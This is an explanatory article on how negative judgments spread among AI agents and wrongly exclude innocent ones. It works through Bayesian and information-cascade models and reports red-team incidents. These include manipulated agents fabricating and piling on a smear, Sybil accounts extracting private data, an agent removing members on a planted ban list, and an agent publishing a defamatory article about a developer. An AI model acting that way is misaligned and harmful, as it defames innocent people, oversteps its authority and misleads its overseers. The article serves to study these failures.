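# Reputational cascades and wrongful exclusion in networks of communicating agents

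## What is a reputational cascade, and when is an exclusion wrongful?

A reputational cascade is the spread of a negative judgment of one agent through a network, in which later agents adopt the judgment mainly because earlier ones did. The agents can be people, companies or computer programs. One agent has a bad experience with a partner, or says it did, and tells others. Some of them stop dealing with the partner and pass the story on. Eventually the whole network may refuse to deal with the partner, even though only one member ever claimed first-hand experience. If the partner is dishonest or incompetent, the refusal protects the other members after only one of them has had a bad experience. Otherwise, they have shut out an innocent member, possibly without anyone having reasoned badly.

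Economists have modelled this sort of copying since the early 1990s, and biologists have studied how gossip helps groups cooperate. The subject now matters for software too, because AI agents have begun to hire, rate and talk about one another.

The phrase "reputational cascade" has an older use in law and political science. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) uses it for cases where people speak and act as if they shared the dominant view, whatever they privately think, because they want approval and fear disapproval. The paper distinguishes this from an informational cascade, in which people who know little base their beliefs on the apparent beliefs of others. Here, "reputational" refers to the reputation of the agent being discussed rather than the speaker's own. These cascades usually work more like informational ones, because agents without evidence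 rely on those who seem to have some. Agents who join in to protect their own standing can add to the pressure, but the definition doesn't require this.

### Agents and how they hear about one another

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as an AI system that observes its environment and acts on it, often in pursuit of a goal. Most current agents combine a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, with software that lets it use tools, keep notes and send messages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that agents work with much less human oversight or help. Words such as "judge" and "refuse" need not imply that an agent has an inner life. Reid and colleagues likewise use "plan" for output that people would associate with planning if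 a person had produced it.

*Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes a market in which agents may hire each other for specialised tasks, buy data or computing power from each other, or manage money on someone's behalf. Each of these dealings exposes one party to the faults of the other. An agent that meets a stranger has no first-hand evidence about it, meaning evidence from its own dealings or observation, so it has to depend on reports. A report is a message in which one agent tells others how a third agent behaved.

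The simplest channel for a report is a direct message. Forums reach many more readers at once. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted about 185,000 active agents, over 4 million posts and 19 million comments on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. In other systems, reports are just numbers. ERC-8004 is a set of public registries on blockchains, where clients can leave a score for any registered agent. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found that it held more than 170,000 registrations and 150,000 pieces of feedback by 13 May 2026, but only 3% to 15% of registrations, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file with a live service behind it.

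A fourth channel is shared memory. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) built Cairn, a system in which an agent looks up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it. Afterwards, the agent submits a score between 0 and 1, optionally with a written reason, and every later agent can consult both.

### From private refusal to removal

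Exclusion is a refusal to deal with an agent, and it varies in severity. In the mildest form, one agent privately declines to work with another, which loses one partner. A filter on a shared score excludes an agent more widely. In one of Chard and colleagues' simulations, agents sent work only to peers with a score of at least 0.5 and enough ratings, so an agent with a low score received no work from any of them. Platforms can also withdraw privileges. On the internal test platform in Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), votes by other agents feed a reputation score, and a low score restricts access to certain tools. Testers also provoked a smear against one agent on that platform. The most severe form is removal from the system, which is one of the possible sanctions in the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026).

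Groups have good reason to keep such penalties. *Tempting the Agent* points out that an agent with a valuable reputation must weigh the quick gain from cheating against the future business it would lose. Without the refusals, it would not lose that business.

An exclusion is wrongful when the excluded agent does not have the fault for which others exclude it. The opposite error, wrongful inclusion, is continuing to deal with an agent that does have the fault. Both terms describe outcomes and imply no blame, so an agent can weigh its evidence perfectly and still exclude another wrongfully. An exclusion is also wrongful if the excluded agent has a different fault, for example if others refuse to deal with it for theft when it is only slow.

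### How much one report should count

Reid and colleagues list poor judgment of peers among the structural risks of multi-agent systems, because agents that struggle to assess each other's competence or credibility can accept flawed information uncritically. We can calculate how far a careful listener should change its opinion, and a small example is enough to explain the rest of the subject.

Suppose nine in ten agents are reliable. A reliable agent gives a partner a bad experience 10% of the time, and an unreliable agent does so 60% of the time. Agents refuse to deal with anyone whose probability of being unreliable is above 0.50. A stranger arrives, and one earlier partner reports a bad experience with it.

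In a group of 1,000 such strangers, each with one earlier partner, 90 of the 900 reliable agents and 60 of the 100 unreliable ones gave that partner a bad experience. Of the resulting 150 complaints, 60 concern unreliable agents, so the probability that the accused is unreliable is 60/150, or 0.40. Most first complaints are about reliable agents because there are so many more of them.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the same answer faster when written in odds. In the wording of the LessWrong entry *Bayes' rule*, the prior odds times the likelihood ratio yield the posterior odds:

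$$\frac{P(\text{unreliable}\mid\text{report})}{P(\text{reliable}\mid\text{report})}=\frac{P(\text{unreliable})}{P(\text{reliable})}\times\frac{P(\text{report}\mid\text{unreliable})}{P(\text{report}\mid\text{reliable})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the accused is unreliable than if it is reliable. Here it is 0.60/0.10 = 6. The odds before any report are 1 to 9, and one bad report makes them 6 to 9. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two converts these odds back into a probability of 6/15 = 0.40. Each further independent bad report multiplies the odds by 6.

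| Independent bad reports | Odds, unreliable to reliable | Probability of being unreliable | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 0.10 | deal |
| 1 | 6 to 9 | 0.40 | deal |
| 2 | 36 to 9 | 0.80 | refuse |
| 3 | 216 to 9 | 0.96 | refuse |

So one bad report should worry the listener but not end the relationship, and a second should end it. Good reports also count, but less. An unreliable agent still satisfies 40% of its partners and a reliable one 90%, so a good report has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.90, or about 0.44. After one bad and one good report, the probability that the agent is unreliable is 0.23, and two good reports do not quite cancel a bad one.

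The second report is independent, and so multiplies the odds by another factor of 6, only if its sender speaks from its own dealings with the accused. If the sender repeats what the first one said, the repetition is equally likely whether the accused is reliable or not, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 0.40. A listener that mistakes the repetition for a second observation arrives at 0.80 and refuses.

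### Why lowering one error tends to raise the other

Each of the 1,000 strangers now has two earlier partners, both of whom report honestly. An agent that refuses a stranger when the probability that the stranger is unreliable is above 0.50 will turn away only those with two bad reports. These are 36 of the 100 unreliable agents and 9 of the 900 reliable ones. A more cautious agent that refuses above 0.20 would also turn away strangers with one bad report.

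| Evidence and threshold | Wrongful exclusions (among 900 reliable agents) | Wrongful inclusions (among 100 unreliable agents) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 reports, refuse above 0.50 | 9 | 64 |
| 2 reports, refuse above 0.20 | 171 | 16 |
| 5 reports, refuse above 0.50 | about 8 | about 32 |

With the same evidence, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so the right threshold depends on how much harm each error does. A threshold of 0.50 suits an agent that loses as much by dealing with an unreliable partner as it gains by dealing with a reliable one. If the loss is four times the gain, 0.20 is correct, and the 171 wrongful exclusions result from sensible caution. They still harm the excluded agents, though, and the agent that sets the threshold may not take that harm into account.

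Better evidence avoids this trade-off. With five honest, independent reports on each stranger instead of two, the original threshold of 0.50 yields slightly fewer wrongful exclusions and half as many wrongful inclusions. But getting those reports requires more agents to risk dealing with strangers.

### Bad luck, mistakes and malice

In the first row of that table, agents turn away 45 strangers, 9 of whom are reliable. Through bad luck, each of those nine disappointed two partners in a row, as 1% of reliable agents will. The reports about them are accurate and nobody miscalculated, but the conclusion that they are unreliable is false. Bad luck is awkward to remedy because no reporter has anything to retract.

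In an honest mistake, the report itself is wrong because the reporter suffered a real failure but blamed the wrong agent. This is easy to do when work passes through several agents. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which code correctly finds the two birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart, Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error reaches the final answer. An observer who sees only the end of the chain could easily accuse an agent that accurately passed on what it received. Guo and colleagues tried eight methods of finding the agent at fault on 1,228 failed runs. Their own method did best, naming the right agent 66.8% of the time on average, with a range of 59% to 84% across five test sets.

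Accusers are less likely to identify the responsible agent when they see less of what happened. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failures and asked language models which agent was responsible. With complete records, the models picked the right agent in 65.9% of cases. When the records showed only what each agent had produced, without the instructions and messages it had received, accuracy fell to about 54%. An agent that complains about an outside partner will normally have the less complete records. Some of the models were already old when the study appeared, so newer ones may do better, but they would still lack the missing information.

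These two studies also disagree about what a fault is. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Guo and colleagues blame the earliest error whose correction would have saved the task, which is the first agent's. Chen and colleagues blame the second agent, because the task could still have been saved until the check failed. So whether excluding the first agent for that failure is wrongful depends on a convention that the agents in a network may never have agreed on.

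Some false reports are less excusable. In the experiments of *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), language-model agents gossiped about who had helped whom. Even in runs where the experimenters had not planted attackers, agents occasionally criticised partners that had cooperated and praised ones that had not.

A malicious agent can accuse a peer without having had a bad experience with it. In their simulations, Chard and colleagues distinguish faulty agents from slanderers. A faulty agent often answers wrongly but rates its peers truthfully, while a slanderer gives every peer the lowest score regardless of what that peer did. Because a slanderer accuses reliable and unreliable agents alike, its report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's opinion of the accused. However, the listener may be unable to distinguish it from an honest report with a likelihood ratio of 6.

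In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) suggest that agents under competitive pressure may share misleading information to put rivals at a disadvantage. This would cost them little. On ERC-8004, Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation at about five and a half US cents on the Ethereum blockchain and under half a cent on the two others they studied. The dishonest party can also be the central host that rules on complaints. In one condition of *Guardrails Between Agents*, the host upheld all 55 of its own false reports, and each one led to a sanction on an innocent agent.

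## Has this happened among AI agents?

This has partly happened. Testers have provoked a pile-on against an innocent agent, and an agent in a laboratory has removed people from a chat server for offences that someone had made up. No known case shows the whole sequence, in which a false report spreads because agents copy one another and others then stop dealing with the target.

Most of the incidents are smears rather than cascades. A false accusation published by one agent is a smear, however many others read it, and becomes a cascade only if other agents adopt it. Exclusion can also happen without a cascade, as when the central host in *Guardrails Between Agents* upheld its own false reports.

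### The smear on Microsoft's test platform

The closest thing to a cascade occurred on Microsoft Research's internal platform. More than 100 agents used it, each acting for a human user and running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a version of GPT-5. A timer activated each agent every few minutes. The agents posted in a public forum, sent direct messages, traded goods and cast votes that affected access to tools. They had been talking for weeks before the tests.

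A tester manipulated one agent into posting a fabricated claim that a second agent was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few others to support the post. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. The accusing agent wrote 108 of them, and the other 41 averaged fewer than five each. Some agents made up supporting details, such as a claim that the target had been trying to find out what access it could get. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. The human user behind the accusing agent had neither written nor approved the post, and nothing in the activity led back to the tester.

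All 42 commenters were responding to one invented claim, so a reader who treated them as independent witnesses would be double counting. The made-up details make this mistake easier, because a comment that adds something new looks like a separate observation.

It is less clear how much of the pile-on was copying. Microsoft Research describes a cycle in which visibility attracted comments, the comments supplied invented evidence, and votes made the post more visible. A cascade would work like that, but the test had no comparison condition. Agents that wake every few minutes may comment at length on any prominent post, so some of the 299 comments could have appeared without any copying. Repeating the accusation with the votes hidden, or without the first few supporters, would have helped to separate copying from a general tendency to comment. The published figures also combine the agents that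 the tester nudged with those that joined in unprompted.

Microsoft Research also does not report whether the target lost access to tools or whether any agent stopped dealing with it. The votes it describes were on the accusation and the dissenting comment, so the clearest sign of reputational harm in this test concerns the agent that objected rather than the target.

### False witnesses and useful warnings

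In another test on the same platform, the tester ran three accounts with official-sounding names and presented them as independent. Security researchers call such accounts Sybil identities. All three told agents about the same fictitious audit and vouched for one another. Many agents complied. One disclosed whom it had been messaging and summarised five of the conversations, and another added the tester's text to its own standing instructions. A third said it had already completed the verification, but the system logs had no record of this.

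The tester was trying to get private information, not ruin anyone's reputation. But the same false agreement could support an accusation, and it would work best on agents cautious enough to ask for a second opinion. Some agents refused, and one rightly objected that "a chorus is not a credential", but Microsoft Research doesn't report how many resisted. Later research has tested defences against Sybil identities more systematically.

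Caution also spread from agent to agent. One agent, instructed only in general terms to protect its user's private data, began posting warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later echoed its language when refusing attacks that had previously worked, and newcomers adopted the norm before facing any attacks themselves. We can't tell how much resistance improved without success rates from before and after. The warnings were accurate, because testers were attacking the platform, but newcomers that accepted them had no more evidence of their own than the agents that joined the smear.

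### Warnings and removals in the laboratory

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty researchers interact with six agents for two weeks and encouraged the researchers to find weaknesses. The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging channels. Two used Claude Opus 4.6 and four used Kimi K2.5. The agents had email accounts and shared chat servers with people and one another.

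In the study's sixteenth case, a researcher separately asked two agents to move a file. One refused and the other complied. Their owner then sent a routine reminder to check email, and both agents posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. The agent that had refused read the other's summary and warned that the researcher was trying the same approach on both of them to probe their systems. The agent that had complied had judged the researcher harmless, but it accepted the warning, asked the owner for guidance and said it would stop complying with such requests from the researcher.

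In this case, one agent passed a negative judgment to another, which led to a partial refusal, and no human had asked for it. This was reasonable, because the first agent's report came from its own dealings and gave the second agent new evidence, and the researcher was in fact testing them. The case involved only two agents, so it doesn't show whether a third or fourth would have adopted the judgment on weaker grounds.

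That exchange prompted the researchers to run the eleventh case after the two weeks had ended. A researcher posed as an agent's owner, told it that someone named "Haman Harasha" was planning to harm the owner and others, and asked it to spread the word. The name should have made the agent hesitate, since it is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the biblical Book of Esther. The agent emailed its full mailing list and other people as well. It also tried to post the claim on Moltbook, but could not because its account had been suspended for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, several participants had written to ask about the message.

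Shapira and colleagues describe the target's reputation as damaged among the agents and the public. Their evidence is that people asked about the message and complained of spam, which does not establish that anyone believed it. The agent sent the smear to many recipients because its apparent owner had told it to, and no other agent is known to have repeated the claim.

The tenth case comes closer to wrongful exclusion. Someone other than the owner planted a false list of banned members, with alleged offences such as violence and breaches of privacy, in a document that one agent treated as its rules. When asked to enforce the bans, the agent removed members from the chat server, including researchers, without needing any other agent to agree. The agent had also shared a link to the rules with a second agent unprompted, and a false list could spread the same way.

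Agents sometimes agreed without any independent check. In the fifteenth case, two agents correctly rejected a stranger who claimed to be their owner, and one called the other's matching conclusion "good redundancy". But both had relied on the owner's chat account, which the stranger said an impostor had taken over. If that had been true, both agents would have made the same mistake.

An accused agent can also make its own position worse. In the seventh case, the original complaint was justified, because the agent had published researchers' names without their consent. One researcher used this to extract ever larger concessions, and the agent removed names, deleted memories and finally promised to leave the server. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines false accusations, using tasks in which an agent's work is correct but the agent cannot access the evidence that would clear it. The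 right response is to leave the work alone and ask for that evidence. The study records whether the agent accepts blame anyway, and whether it then damages the correct work. Other agents in a network could mistake such a confession for first-hand evidence, since the accused agent seems best placed to know what it did.

These cases show that such failures are possible with these models, but they are little evidence of how often the failures would occur in ordinary use. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, did not record every failed attempt, and note that several researchers had tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded.

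### How agents gossip when nobody is testing them

*Do AI Agents Gossip?* (Hua, Lin and Hsieh, 2026) examined agents outside a planned attack, comparing Moltbook's first seven weeks with PTT, a large Taiwanese bulletin board for people. It defined gossip as praise or criticism of a specific third party who was absent from the conversation. In random samples of 1,500 posts from each site, gossip made up 2.5% of posts on Moltbook and 35.4% on PTT. Automated posts about digital tokens made up more than half of the Moltbook sample, but excluding them raises the agents' share only to 5.8%. About two-thirds of the agents' gossip concerned other agents.

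Agents gossiped less than people did, but once an agent had judged someone, others seldom objected.

| Replies to gossip | AI agents on Moltbook | People on PTT |
|---|---|---|
| First reply agrees | 73.8% | 55.0% |
| First reply challenges | 6.6% | 26.0% |
| Thread contains at least one challenge | 21.3% | 65.1% |
| No challenge follows the first agreeing reply | 83.6% | 44.7% |

The human threads were longer, which gave dissent more chances to appear, but the gap remained when Hua and colleagues compared threads cut to the same length. The last row matters most for cascades. Of 55 agent threads in which a reply agreed with the original judgment, 46 contained no later challenge. An agent reading one of those 46 threads would see no later sign of doubt, whether or not the judgment was true.

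However, agreement is a fault only if the judgments were wrong or the agents had no grounds for them, and the study checked neither. In more than a third of the cases where agents discussed their peers, they cited a quotation or document, and bare hearsay was rare, so they may sometimes have agreed because the evidence was good. The sample is also small (61 usable agent threads), and the two sites differ in language and subject matter. A language model classified the replies and may share blind spots with the agents that wrote them. The study did not follow what happened to the targets, so it offers no evidence of exclusion.

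*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) simulates a network in which some agents plant fabricated claims in messages and web articles. Honest agents may accept the claims, remember them and republish them, so the claims can survive after the fabricators have left. The study concerns false claims in general, but an accusation could persist in the same way.

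### The article about Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an AI agent attacked a real person's reputation outside the laboratory. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) is an account by the target, Scott Shambaugh. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library that programmers download about 130 million times a month. The project requires any new code to have a human behind it who can show that they understand it. When an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change, Shambaugh closed the request. The agent then researched him and published an article that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition, and presented invented details as fact.

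The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh examined the operator's statement in another instalment of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog. The operator called the project a "social experiment" and denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it appeared. The operator said they had sent the agent only short messages and had told it to act more professionally after complaints about the article. A configuration file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. The agent published an apology, but the operator left it running for six days after the attack.

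Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the article without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. His main evidence includes 59 hours of continuous activity, too long for one person to have kept up. But he explained in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* that the article took up only an hour or two of that time. The activity therefore makes a human impostor unlikely, but is weaker evidence against a brief instruction from the operator.

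This was a single smear, and there is no evidence that other agents adopted the accusation or that Shambaugh lost work because of it. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* treated him as the injured party. He was more worried about later readers, such as an employer's chatbot that finds the article while reviewing his job application and repeats its charges. A second false account followed. According to the instalment on forensics in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, AI-fabricated quotations about the affair ended up in the work of a reporter at the news site Ars Technica. This was a new error about him and did not repeat the agent's accusation.

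A few weeks later, another agent publicly criticised people who had turned it away, this time on Wikipedia. Editors had blocked the agent, TomWikiAssist, for running unapproved automated scripts. As Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* reports, the agent conceded that the block followed the rules, so the exclusion was not wrongful. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes several complaints the agent published about its treatment, and The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* adds that it filed a conduct complaint against human editors. No cascade is known to have followed.

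Nobody seems to keep a systematic record of such incidents. On 14 November 2026, Matias (2026) asked on the social network Mastodon whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation. The only example in the post was Shambaugh's.

### Gossip between chatbots

An accusation can also reach other AI systems without any agent sending them a message. Krueger and Osler (2025) argue in *AI Gossip* that chatbots gossip to users and to one another. They define gossip as talk about an absent third party that goes beyond common knowledge and usually accuses that party of breaking some norm. They do not assume that chatbots are conscious or enjoy gossiping.

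Their main example is Kevin Roose, a reporter at the *New York Times*. In 2023 he published an unsettling conversation with Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing, and Microsoft soon restricted it. Over the following months, friends and readers sent Roose hostile answers that other companies' chatbots had given when asked about him. Google's Gemini criticised his "focus on sensationalism", and a reply from Meta's Llama 3 ended with "I hate Kevin Roose". AI researchers thought these later models had probably been trained on online discussion of the Sydney affair.

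Krueger and Osler also infer that the hostility passed from one bot to the next, because people had not been making these particular accusations. A simpler explanation is that several models may have learned from the same articles about Sydney and arrived at similar criticisms separately, especially when a user asked how they felt about Roose. To show that the hostility spread between models, someone would have to find one model's remarks about Roose in another's training data and show that removing them changed the second model's answers. In either case, the chatbots' agreement would add little evidence against him, because their answers would share a source.

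The paper calls gossip between bots "feral" because it lacks the checks that restrain human gossip. A person who tells an absurd story about a colleague risks losing the listener's trust, but on this view bots can keep embellishing. The agent that sent out a warning about a biblical villain is an example. Yet some agents on Microsoft's platform rejected false agreement, and one openly challenged the smear, so checks do exist, though they are weak or uneven. University of Exeter's *Feral AI gossip with the potential to spread damage and shame* reports a further prediction by Krueger and Osler that people will deliberately feed gossip to bots so that the bots spread it.

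Krueger and Osler also list simpler errors from 2023, when ChatGPT falsely linked an Australian mayor to bribery, a radio host to embezzlement and a law professor to sexual harassment. Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) discusses a later dispute, the activist Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google over statements by its AI tools. Such an error can do serious harm, but a false statement from a single company's system is not a cascade.

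The most serious harm here would be what Krueger and Osler call blacklisting. They suggest that an employer who consulted a chatbot about Roose might have hesitated to hire him, and he might never have learned why. Refusals between agents can be just as hard to see. If an agent silently chooses another partner, researchers cannot count the refusal unless the platform records dealings that did not take place, so the lack of documented exclusions is only weak evidence that they are rare.

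## How can agents that reason well all reject an innocent one?

A whole network can refuse to deal with a reliable agent even if nobody lies, miscalculates or makes an accusation. This can happen when agents decide one after another and see what earlier agents chose but not why. Two economics papers published in 1992 independently made versions of this argument: Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Both describe an information cascade, a sequence of choices in which each agent rationally ignores its own evidence and copies those before it.

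### The model, agent by agent

The version by Bikhchandani and colleagues is easier to work through. A newcomer joins a network and is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. The members decide in a fixed order whether to deal with it. Before deciding, each member privately gives the newcomer a small trial job, and 70% of the time the result correctly shows whether the newcomer is reliable. Each member sees the earlier members' choices but not their trial results. A member that finds both possibilities equally likely tosses a coin.

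Suppose the newcomer is reliable but fails its first two trials. Agent 1 knows only that the newcomer failed. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33, in favor of unreliability, so agent 1 puts the probability that the newcomer is unreliable at 0.70 and refuses.

Agent 2 sees the refusal and infers that agent 1 saw a failure. Agent 2's own trial also failed, so it refuses too. If its trial had gone well, the two results would have cancelled out and agent 2 would have tossed a coin.

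Agent 3 has seen the newcomer pass. It can infer a failure from agent 1's refusal, but agent 2's refusal is weaker evidence, because agent 2 might have seen a pass and then tossed a coin. After one refusal, agent 2 would refuse an unreliable newcomer 85% of the time (the 70% of cases with a failure, plus half of the 30% with a pass) and a reliable one 65% of the time. Agent 2's refusal therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.65, or 1.31. Multiplying this by 2.33 for agent 1's inferred failure gives odds of 3.05 to 1 that the newcomer is unreliable. Agent 3's own good result divides these odds by 2.33, to 1.31 to 1. Agent 3 refuses despite that result, because the probability that the newcomer is unreliable is still 0.57.

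Agent 4 can work out that agent 3 would have refused whatever its own trial showed, so the third refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. Agent 4 is therefore in the same position as agent 3 and refuses even if its own trial went well, as does every later agent. In a network of 1,000, about 700 members would see a reliable newcomer pass its trial. Together, those results would clear the newcomer almost beyond doubt, but no one can infer them from the refusals.

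### How often the network is wrong

Let *p* be the chance that a trial gives the right result, and suppose again that the newcomer is reliable. Agent 1 refuses with probability 1 − *p*. If it does, agent 2 refuses with probability (1 − *p*) + *p*/2, or (2 − *p*)/2. The probability that both refuse and start a cascade of refusals is therefore (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2, which is 0.195 when *p* is 0.7.

By the same reasoning, both deal with the newcomer with probability *p*(1 + *p*)/2, or 0.595, and a cascade of acceptance begins. In the remaining 21% of cases they choose differently. Their evidence then cancels out, agent 3 is in the position agent 1 was in, and the process starts again. It continues until some pair agrees, so the chance of ending in the wrong cascade is the chance that a pair wrongly refuses, divided by the chance that a pair agrees at all:

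$$\frac{(1-p)(2-p)/2}{1-p(1-p)}=\frac{(1-p)(2-p)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

For *p* = 0.7 this is 0.195/0.79, or about 25%. The model is symmetrical, so an unreliable newcomer has the same 25% chance of universal acceptance. Cascades also start quickly, and the chance that none has started after six agents is below 1%.

| Accuracy of each trial | One agent deciding alone is wrong | Network that sees only choices is wrong | Majority of 21 pooled trials is wrong |
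|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 17% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 3% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | under 0.1% |

Watching one another makes agents only slightly more accurate than a single agent, no matter how large the network is. Twenty-one agents that shared their results would be far more accurate.

### What the result depends on

Agents that reason well can keep rejecting an innocent one only if the evidence behind earlier choices stays hidden. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare the model with one in which agents see their predecessors' evidence as well as their choices. Agents in both models make the same choices until a cascade starts. After that, agents who can see the evidence keep adding to it, and a long enough run of good results will reverse a wrong verdict. This is a reason to prefer reports that describe what happened over bare scores and lists of banned agents.

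Choices also have to be coarse. When agents can only deal or refuse, others can't see whether they were nearly certain or almost undecided. If agents could instead choose how much work to give the newcomer, agent 3 in the example would offer more than agent 2, and agent 4 could tell that the third trial had gone well. *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2018) credits Lee (1993) with the general result that learning from others is efficient when actions fully reveal the information behind them. Banerjee's agents herd despite having a continuous range of options, but only because a single option has any payoff, so a near miss earns nothing.

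The order in which agents decide affects how often the network is wrong. Suppose agent 1's trials are right 71% of the time, everyone else's are right 70% of the time, and all of them know this. Agent 2 then does better to copy agent 1 than to trust its own result, so the whole network repeats agent 1's verdict and is wrong 29% of the time. If agent 1 is right only 69% of the time, agent 2 goes by its own result. More evidence comes out before a cascade starts, and the chance of a wrong verdict falls to about 20%. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that the least accurate agents should perhaps decide first, though they find it hard to see how that order would arise by itself. Another remedy is to hide early choices from other agents until several have decided.

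Finally, no agent can have very strong evidence. A trial that is right 70% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 2.33, which is too low to overcome odds of 3.05 to 1 that the newcomer is unreliable. A trial that is right 80% of the time has a ratio of 4. An agent that saw the newcomer pass such a trial would put the probability of unreliability at 0.43 and deal, and others who knew how accurate the trial was would treat that decision as evidence. Smith and Sørensen (2000) showed that when there is no limit to how strong private evidence can be, agents eventually learn the truth, because someone arrives with evidence strong enough to outweigh any number of predecessors, such as a complete log of the disputed job. But this may take a long time, and the excluded agent loses business while it waits.

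### When most agents are reliable

A cascade of refusals starts easily when the prior odds are even. In the earlier example, however, nine in ten strangers are reliable, and one bad experience is not enough to make an agent refuse. The first agent would deal whatever its own experience, so later agents learn nothing from its choice. Each of them is therefore in the same position and also deals.

This is also a cascade, but one of acceptance, and it begins with the first agent. No stranger loses business, whether reliable or not. If agents each have one experience and see only one another's choices, nobody in this network will ever exclude anyone unless someone also reports the experience behind a choice.

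The protection weakens once agents have more than one dealing each. Suppose agent 1 has dealt with the stranger twice and would refuse only if both dealings went badly. Its refusal is equivalent to two bad reports. An onlooker with no evidence arrives at 0.80, and even one whose only dealing went well arrives at 0.64 and refuses. Reliable agents rarely disappoint a partner twice in a row, so such cascades would seldom start. But one visible refusal could start one, because the others know that a careful agent refuses only on strong evidence.

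### Why a little new evidence can end a cascade

A cascade of this sort is fragile. In the worked example, a thousand refusals contain no more information than the first two. Suppose the newcomer then passes a published test that is right only 60% of the time, weaker evidence than any member's own trial. The odds that the newcomer is unreliable fall from 3.05:1 to about 2.03:1. The next agent to see a good trial result puts the probability that the newcomer is unreliable at 0.47 and deals with it, while an agent with a bad result still refuses. Because choices again depend on each agent's own trial, others can learn from them.

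Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much such disclosures help when each agent's evidence is right 75% of the time. Without public evidence, the network reaches the correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one disclosure per thousand agents raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. But weak public evidence released before anyone has decided can leave some agents worse off, because early agents may stop acting on their own evidence, so others never learn it.

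Other pressures to conform, such as punishment for dealing with an outcast or a preference for agreeing with one another, grow as more agents join in. An exclusion that survives good public evidence therefore probably has a cause outside the model. The model also assumes that new evidence can appear, which may be untrue once everyone has stopped dealing with the newcomer.

### What people do in the laboratory

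A cascade's fragility depends on agents knowing how little evidence the crowd has. Anderson and Holt (1997) ran the classic test of the model in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. Participants took turns guessing which of two urns the experimenters were using. Before guessing, each privately saw one ball, which pointed to the right urn two times in three, and heard the earlier guesses. Cascades formed in most rounds where the draws made one possible, and some led participants to the wrong urn. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the effect and also observed substantial cascades when participants had an incentive to agree with others. Agents that join a pile-on to protect their own standing have a similar incentive.

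People copy others less readily than the model predicts. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 such experiments and found that the average participant went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. A participant trying to be right as often as possible would do so whenever the evidence was more likely wrong than right. When following others was the better choice, participants did so only 44% of the time.

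That estimate somewhat understated how well participants did. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, repeated the analysis on about 30,700 decisions, using the true accuracy of the evidence where Weizsäcker had estimated it from the data. The figure rose from 44% to 60%, and people switched at a lower probability, 0.61, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. The bias remained but cost participants little, since they still earned 87% of what the best choices would have paid.

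The bias can help the accused. Agent 3 in the worked example refused at a probability of 0.57, but a person in that position who switches only at 0.61 would trust the good trial and deal with the newcomer. This might be a slight mistake for that person, but it would reveal the trial result to everyone else.

The protection fails when the crowd is larger. In an experiment by March and Ziegelmeyer, participants saw the guesses of people who guessed one after another, each with private evidence that was right 67% of the time. Some participants had evidence that was right 86% of the time. They should always have trusted it, because the guesses they saw never contained more than about two people's worth of evidence. Yet when the guesses against their evidence outnumbered those supporting it by four or more, the average participant in this group went along with the majority. They would have earned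 more if they hadn't seen anyone else's guesses.

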